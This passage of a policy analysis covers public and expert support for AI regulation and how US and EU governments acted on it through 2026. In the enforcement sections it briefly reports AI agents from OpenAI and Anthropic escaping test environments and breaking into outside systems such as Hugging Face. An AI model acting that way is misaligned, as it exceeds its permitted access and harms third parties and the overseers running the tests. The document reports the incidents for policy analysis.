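Among people with an opinion, the British and EU publics are equally likely to support regulation, and the 14-point gap between them comes from "don't know" answers. The policy professionals Povaddo surveyed are presumably less likely than the public to answer "don't know", and that alone could make their support for regulation higher without any real disagreement.

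Other British polls have produced higher figures with questions that are easier to agree with. In Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), 72% of 3,513 UK residents said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports a later poll of 1,928 UK adults that asked about regulation in more detail. In that poll, 89% called independent regulation of AI important, and only 1% called it "not at all" important. Also, 89% wanted companies to prove AI products were safe before launch, even if this slowed things down.

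Parker works for the Ada Lovelace Institute and was arguing for binding rules, and it is easy for respondents to call something "important". But respondents supported strong powers when asked about specific ones. 89% would let the government or regulators halt the use and distribution of harmful AI, and 82% supported mandatory safety testing. Only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries if this meant lighter rules.

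Support for a regulator extends beyond Britain. Sacchi and Buzzelli report an eleven-country survey from spring 2024 in which a majority in every country wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. Support ranged from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the UK. Respondents most wanted strict rules on AI at work in scenarios where job losses brought companies no extra profit, and much less when AI also created jobs. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the employment scenario affected answers more than ideology did.

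In a YouGov poll, between 73% and 87% of people in six EU countries opposed letting technology companies train AI on personal data without asking first (Palstra, 2026, *YouGov poll shows overwhelming majority of Europeans do not want Big Tech*). People vs Big Tech, which commissioned the poll, is campaigning against an EU proposal that would make this easier. The poll is better evidence of opinion on privacy than on AI safety.

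Continental Europeans agree with Americans and Britons on rules, but fewer of them think AI is already doing harm. In a survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries by the pollster Mandate, described in Social Europe, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI was already harming society, compared with 35% of continental Europeans. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, more than 40% were neutral or unsure about AI's merits. Many continental Europeans seem to want safeguards even though they haven't yet decided what they think of AI.

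### Do policymakers listen?

Governments have invited the public to comment on AI policy, but few people have responded. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examines consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia. It covers how each government publicised its consultation, what background material it supplied, who replied and whether officials used the answers.

The US consultation in February and March 2024 covered AI models that anyone can download and drew 326 comments, about one for every million Americans. Officials asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Colombia released a draft plan for AI two days before its consultation opened, gave people just over a week to reply and received 73 responses. The final plan, published six days after the deadline, had the same structure and content as the draft.

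Australia made more effort. It allowed two months for comments in 2023, held a virtual town hall and eleven roundtables, and received 510 submissions. The government then published a report on the feedback and set up a temporary expert group to help design safeguards. Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive, because none changed its policies to reflect the comments. That is slightly unfair to Australia, since setting up the group at least partly met requests for specialised oversight.

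According to the study's press release, George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025), most submissions came from academics, firms and policy insiders. This fits Colombia, where academics alone sent 58%, but not the US, where individuals sent 241 of the 326 comments (74%), 81 of them anonymously. Some of these individuals may have been insiders, as Aaronson and Moreno believe, but nobody can tell how many.

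The study is good evidence that consultations reach few people and that officials rarely explain what they did with the answers. It is weaker evidence that governments ignore public opinion, because people who volunteer comments are not a representative sample of the public. For example, the anonymous US commenters strongly favoured openly available models, and an official who did what they asked might have moved further from majority opinion. Officials can also learn what voters want from polls, elections and constituents' letters, none of which the study examined. The study covered no European government, and all three consultations ended before April 2024.

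Many citizens expect officials to ignore them. Aaronson and Moreno cite a finding by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that only 32% of people across its member countries think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation. In the poll Parker describes, 84% of Britons were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI.

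### A shared demand with different motives

Most policy professionals and most of the public want AI to be regulated, in both the US and Europe. Differences in the questions and in the share of undecided respondents could account for the remaining gap between the two groups. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* notes, however, that few people agree on what to tackle first or who should be responsible.

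The two groups do seem to feel differently about AI itself. In Povaddo's 2024 survey, 78% of policy professionals thought AI's potential benefits outweighed its risks. In Annenberg's latest interviews, only 18% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on their country over the next ten years, while 39% expected a negative one. In the King's College London study, 24% of Britons agreed that AI was positive for humanity and 39% disagreed. The professionals answered two years earlier and may have become gloomier since, but they started with a much more favorable view than the public's.

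People who like AI may want rules that help others trust and adopt it, while people who dislike it may want rules that slow it down. British employers are also much keener on AI than the public, yet they were just as likely to want close regulation to prevent harm. When asked to choose between protecting jobs and encouraging businesses to adopt AI for growth, however, the public chose jobs by 53% to 22%, while employers split 48% to 47%. If policy professionals think more like employers on this point, they could disagree with the public once a government has to decide whether its AI rules should protect jobs.

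## Are governments falling short?

The record as of early May 2026 supports the respondents' view that governments were falling short. The United States had no general AI law, and President Trump was trying to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. The EU had a general law but could not yet punish the makers of the most powerful models for breaking it, and was about to delay many of the law's other rules.

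Soon after Povaddo's interviews, EU negotiators agreed on 7 May to amend the AI Act, and on 21 May Trump postponed an order on reviewing frontier models.

### The United States in May 2026

In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which called for one "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI in place of differing state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one directed federal agencies to put pressure on the states. The order, published by the White House as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), required the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the laws it considered onerous. States on the list would lose some federal broadband money, and other agencies were to consider withholding grants from states that enforced such laws.

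Trump also told advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws. The bill was to exempt laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI.

States had been legislating on subjects including discrimination by algorithms, deepfakes and transparency, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). Trump's order singled out a Colorado law meant to prevent such discrimination. The consultancy FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) reports that on 24 April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against the Colorado law by Elon Musk's company xAI, arguing that the law violates the constitutional right to equal protection. The newsletter also describes a less visible effect of the campaign. Florida's Senate voted 37–1 for a bill that would have made chatbot platforms share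 children's conversations with their parents, but the speaker of the state's House refused to take it up, preferring to wait for Congress. Trump's proposed preemption exempted child safety, so it would probably have spared much of that bill.

There was some federal legislation. From 19 May the Take It Down Act gave online platforms 48 hours to remove sexually explicit images published without consent. The Senate Judiciary Committee had also unanimously approved a bill to protect children from harmful chatbots. For frontier models, however, the government relied on voluntary cooperation. On 5 May Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test new models before release.

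On 21 May, Trump called off the signing of an executive order that would have turned such testing into a formal but still voluntary scheme. He was worried about anything that might "get in the way" of the US lead over China, according to FGS Global's newsletter of 29 May. The lobbying firm BGR adds in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had reportedly raised concerns. The White House could not agree even on a voluntary scheme, so it was a long way from a binding one.

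### The EU in May 2026

The AI Act takes effect in stages. By May 2026 it had banned a few practices, such as unfairly scoring people in ways that threaten their rights. Since August 2025 it had also required makers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of the most advanced models also had to address large-scale risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. But the European Commission could not enforce any of these duties on model makers until 2 August 2026.

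That gap mattered when Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos in April, because the Commission could not compel access to it. Regulators depended on companies volunteering their models (The Decoder, *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI offered access to a new cybersecurity model. Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament about Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, and a Commission spokesperson said it would get access, if needed, once its powers began (IAPP, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

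The largest remaining part of the Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Those rules were due to start in August 2026, but companies still lacked much of what they needed to comply because the Commission had missed a February deadline for guidance on which systems counted as high-risk, and the technical standards were unfinished. *Reading Between the Lines* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, calls this a "structural deficiency". The paper's readers are non-European AI companies, which have an interest in lighter rules, but the missed deadline is documented.

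The Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU technology law. On 7 May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a version of the delay, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*. They moved the start of most rules for high-risk AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. They also banned "nudifier" tools, which create sexual images of real people without their consent, after users of xAI's chatbot Grok had made thousands of such images.

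This deal was only partly a retreat. It postponed rules that had not started, but according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amended law, it cancelled nothing already in force and raised the number of banned practices from eight to ten. Still, the 16-month delay is a real loss of protection for someone worried about biased hiring software.

### The US from June to December

Trump signed an order on model review on 2 June after all. BGR calls it a scaled-back version, but Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) found it nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. Negotiators may have trimmed the order before that draft, since it allows 30 days for review, while a daily briefing, *U.S. Frontier-Model Review Stalls; EU Sets Timelines* (2026), mentions reported review periods of up to 90 days.

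Under the scheme set out in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials first develop a classified test of how well models can carry out or prevent cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. The order rules out using this process to create a licence or any other compulsory approval. Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological weapon would not be covered.

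The government soon went beyond voluntary review. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline, and it later let Mythos return in limited form with more safeguards, according to *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026). US officials can therefore intervene without a mandatory framework, but companies and the public have less idea of when they will.

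Congress has produced many proposals for binding rules. Two days after Trump's order, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page House draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups objected to the freeze (Tech Times, 2026, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*). A safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

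By September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The most important talks were between three senators: Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They were considering a bill that would require developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophes, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text, and they disagreed over who should run the safety tests.

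On 4 October Trump announced a federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. A task force can coordinate agencies, but only Congress can give them broad new powers over AI companies.

Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect differing state laws to survive but think a federal standard has become more likely. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

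### The EU from August to December

The amended AI Act took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline for high-risk systems. On 2 August the Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes, restrict a model's sale, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Also from 2 August, chatbots had to tell users that they were not human, and deepfakes had to carry labels.

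The Commission first acted on 24 August, when it sent formal questions to model makers. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). Those with the most advanced models got extra questions about how they handled large-scale risks (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A week later the Commission brought ChatGPT under stricter duties in a separate law, the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content online (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, 2026).

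The hardest case so far involves the AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke into outside organisations' systems during tests in 2026. The Commission is looking into both companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. The Commission was still gathering information in November, more than three months after gaining its powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked the two companies that month how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since.

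The ban on nudifiers took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher. Older AI systems also had to start marking their output in a form that computers can detect (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

### International promises

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree on a global framework for AI risks within a year, according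 to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

Neither appeal is binding, but a shared alert system could still be useful because an AI agent that breaks into computers in one country can easily reach those in another. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, EU officials are pursuing a wider agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and they hope that Trump's weaker position in Congress will help.

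### Five ways to fall short

Respondents who said that governments were falling short could have meant that governments had no law, had a weak one, acted too slowly, enforced the law poorly, or didn't understand the technology. The main problem in the US is the lack of a law, while the main problems in the EU are slowness and poor enforcement.

| Possible failing | United States | European Union |
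|---|---|---|
| No law | Largely true: some federal rules on particular harms and many state laws, but no general law | False |
| Weak law | True for frontier models, where review is voluntary and limited to cyber capabilities | Mostly false on paper, but much depends on what companies report about themselves |
| Slow law | True: the main bills are still drafts | True: most high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
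| Poor enforcement | Hard to judge with few federal rules to enforce; officials act case by case | True of several member states; too early to judge the Commission |
| Too little expertise | Partly true: strong in cybersecurity, weaker in Congress | True: small teams, dependent on companies for access and information |

How the Commission would detect violations is a bigger problem than the size of the fines. In an open letter that Uuk describes, safety groups and researchers complained that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about test results and computing power. The Commission has had the power to evaluate models since August, but it needs skilled staff to use it.

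Delay can be reasonable. Applying the high-risk rules without standards would have made companies guess how to comply, and a small company might have guessed wrong or left the market. But the Commission contributed to the problem by missing its own deadline, and the rules won't protect people who lose a job to a biased algorithm before December 2027, whatever the reason for the delay.

The Commission has been prompt but mild in its enforcement. It sent its first questions 22 days after its powers began, which is fast for a new regulator. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that wants strict enforcement, said in Soares' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026) that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years. The six months end in early February 2027.

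Some member states are much further behind. All 27 had until August 2025 to give the Commission a single contact point for their national regulators, but only eight had done so by March 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao 高, 2026) takes this figure from a European Parliament briefing. As the nudifier ban approached, 81 members of the Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing it, according to *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026). National regulators have to police most AI products, so a victim's protection may depend on where they live.

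The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, had 145 staff in July. A Commission official told Soares that 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The compliance team has roughly one person for each of the more than 30 companies it has to question. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, but whether it gets them depends on the EU's 2027 budget. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the office, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

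The limits of this set-up showed in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and EU regulators found out because the companies told them. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. But Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed them before announcing their incidents, according to a news report carried by Euronext.

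In the US, the National Security Agency probably knows more about cyberattacks than any European regulator. The Commerce Department has an AI testing centre, though universities, companies and policy groups wrote to Congress in April asking for more funding for it. Legislators in both the US and Europe have less expertise. In December 2025 the German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic think tank, took three US state lawmakers to meet officials in Paris and Brussels. Its account, *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"*, concludes that lawmakers tend to know one part of the subject, such as child safety or data centres, and miss how their bills affect the rest. The paper also suggests that the AI Office consider hiring from outside the EU.

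The evidence therefore supports the respondents' view that governments are falling short, but Europeans and Americans who gave this answer probably had different failings in mind. If a European wanted faster enforcement and an American wanted a first federal law, their answers would count as agreement, but no single reform would satisfy both.

### Would more regulation do harm?

All of this assumes that governments should do more, which some officials and companies reject. Their most influential argument is about China. They say that AI brings military and economic power, and that a country that slows its own companies does not slow its rivals. If the US lead is short, a few cautious rules could make the US lose it to a government that US voters cannot influence, and the world would get the same dangerous systems with less say over their safety. Trump relied on this argument in both the December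 2025 order and the May 2026 postponement.

How much a rule reduces a country's lead depends on whether it delays releases or research. Suppose US companies are six months ahead and every new model has to wait 30 days before release. The lead in released models drops to five months and stays there, because developers keep working during the wait. A rule that slowed US research by a sixth would be much worse, because the US would make ten months of progress each year while its rival made twelve, and the lead would be gone in three years. The argument is therefore a strong objection to a unilateral slowdown but a weak one to a short review.

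Some regulation could protect the US lead in AI. A rule that makes companies secure their models against theft costs them money but keeps the models out of rivals' hands. Trump said on 15 May that the US and China had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails", and such an agreement would give both countries less reason to race.

Opponents of regulation often cite Europe as a warning. The German Marshall Fund argues that the AI Act can hardly explain Europe's lag, because many of its provisions had not taken effect. It instead blames divided capital markets, energy costs, a shortage of talent and limited access to computing power. This argument is persuasive about the Act but doesn't rule out regulation in general as a cause. Investors may react to rules years before they apply, and the 2024 Draghi report on the EU's economy identified regulation as a significant obstacle. The Commission's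 researchers acknowledge, in a passage quoted by King & Spalding, that "only implementation" can show how the burden falls on companies of different sizes.

### Who would benefit from the rules?

Others fear that the largest companies would capture any regulator. These companies employ most of the people who understand frontier models, can pay for audits that would bankrupt a newcomer, and have lobbyists to shape the details of the rules. A law written to restrain them could protect them from competition. OpenAI's political strategy gives this worry some support. FGS Global cites a Politico report that the company was seeking technology-friendly rules state by state while Congress made little progress.

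Legislators can reduce the risk by aiming rules only at the biggest developers. The House draft would require audits of four named companies, and the Senate plan would apply only to the most advanced models, so a start-up building an app on someone else's model would escape most of the cost. The regulated companies could still influence their regulator, but they have influence without binding rules too. Under Trump's voluntary scheme, developers decide whether to submit a model and help choose which partners get early access to it. Many Americans already suspect that companies design proposed rules for their own benefit, so a regulator with its own engineers and test results would be easier to trust than one that relies on the companies' reports.

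State laws raise a similar concern about small firms. A company that sells software nationwide may have to follow dozens of laws with different definitions, deadlines and paperwork. If complying with each law cost $20,000, complying with fifty would cost $1 million, which Google could easily afford but which might put a start-up out of business. The White House makes this argument in its December 2025 order and adds that some states try to regulate conduct beyond their borders.

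This is a good argument for a national standard, but a weaker one for blocking state laws before a standard exists. The $1 million figure is too high if one set of documents satisfies several states, or if some laws cover only products a company doesn't sell. Nobody has shown the real total. Europe's experience suggests that a single law wouldn't remove all the differences either, since national regulators are still at very different stages even though the AI Act applies across the EU. The best compromise in principle is a federal law that matches the protection in the stronger state laws and then replaces them. Most US voters would probably accept that, since half of them want states to regulate only until Congress acts.

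### Are better defences a substitute?

Another objection is that new rules for models are the wrong priority. Capabilities spread, so a rule that restrains today's leading companies may do little about a similar model that anyone can download two years later. A hospital that has fixed the flaws in its software is safer from attackers whichever model they use. Laws also need competent officials to work, so on this view governments should first build up their agencies and society's defences.

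Much of Trump's June order follows this approach. It directs agencies to strengthen government computer systems, creates a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws, and is meant to get defensive tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These measures are worth having whether or not Congress passes a model law, and they face less opposition.

But defenders need advance warning. With a month's notice that a new model can find flaws in hospital software, technicians could fix the flaws before attackers can use the model. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer can decline to give that notice. Better defences also do little about mistakes inside a developer. Stronger security at Hugging Face might have stopped OpenAI's agents, but it would not have stopped OpenAI from running a test that they could escape from. For some dangers, such as an engineered virus, it makes sense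 to act at the source as well, because recovery is much harder than prevention. The two approaches conflict more over money and staff than in principle.

### Why hasn't broad support produced a law?

Nine in ten respondents called regulation necessary, but legislatures vote on specific bills. Suppose 90% of people want a law and a bill has three disputed terms: government testing, a power to block models and an end to state rules. If 70% of the supporters accept each term, and their views on the three are unrelated, only 34% of them accept all three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), or 31% of everyone. Real support would be higher because many people would accept a bill with one term they dislike, but a very large majority can still shrink without anyone changing their mind about regulation.

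The House draft ran into this problem. It included audits for people worried about powerful models and a three-year freeze on state laws for people worried about rules that differ between states. Unions objected to the freeze and the safety group thought the audits offered too little, though both could have told a pollster that AI must be regulated.

Disputes over who should regulate can also sink a bill with popular aims. In the Senate talks, Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models, but the negotiators had not settled who would run the tests. The choice matters because a company that tests its own model controls what the public learns about it. Government testing would need staff and secure computers, and officials might use it to punish a company they disliked.

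Someone who wants regulation may still oppose it if it delays a useful product, weakens their employer or gives power to a president they distrust. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat, has proposed reducing some of these drawbacks by protecting developers that meet the best safety practices from state liability law. But people harmed by AI might then find it harder to sue, so his plan would shift some of the losses from companies to them.

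Legislators agree much more easily when the harm is specific and hardly anyone defends it. Within months of the Grok scandal, the EU agreed to ban nudifiers, as part of a package that also delayed and eased other rules. In the US, the Take It Down Act is in force and the chatbot bill passed its committee unanimously. Cruz voted for the bill but objected to a complete ban on minors using chatbots because he thought some uses were beneficial. Frontier models are harder to legislate for because their worst harms are still hypothetical, their benefits are large, and the same model can help a hospital find security flaws and a criminal exploit them.
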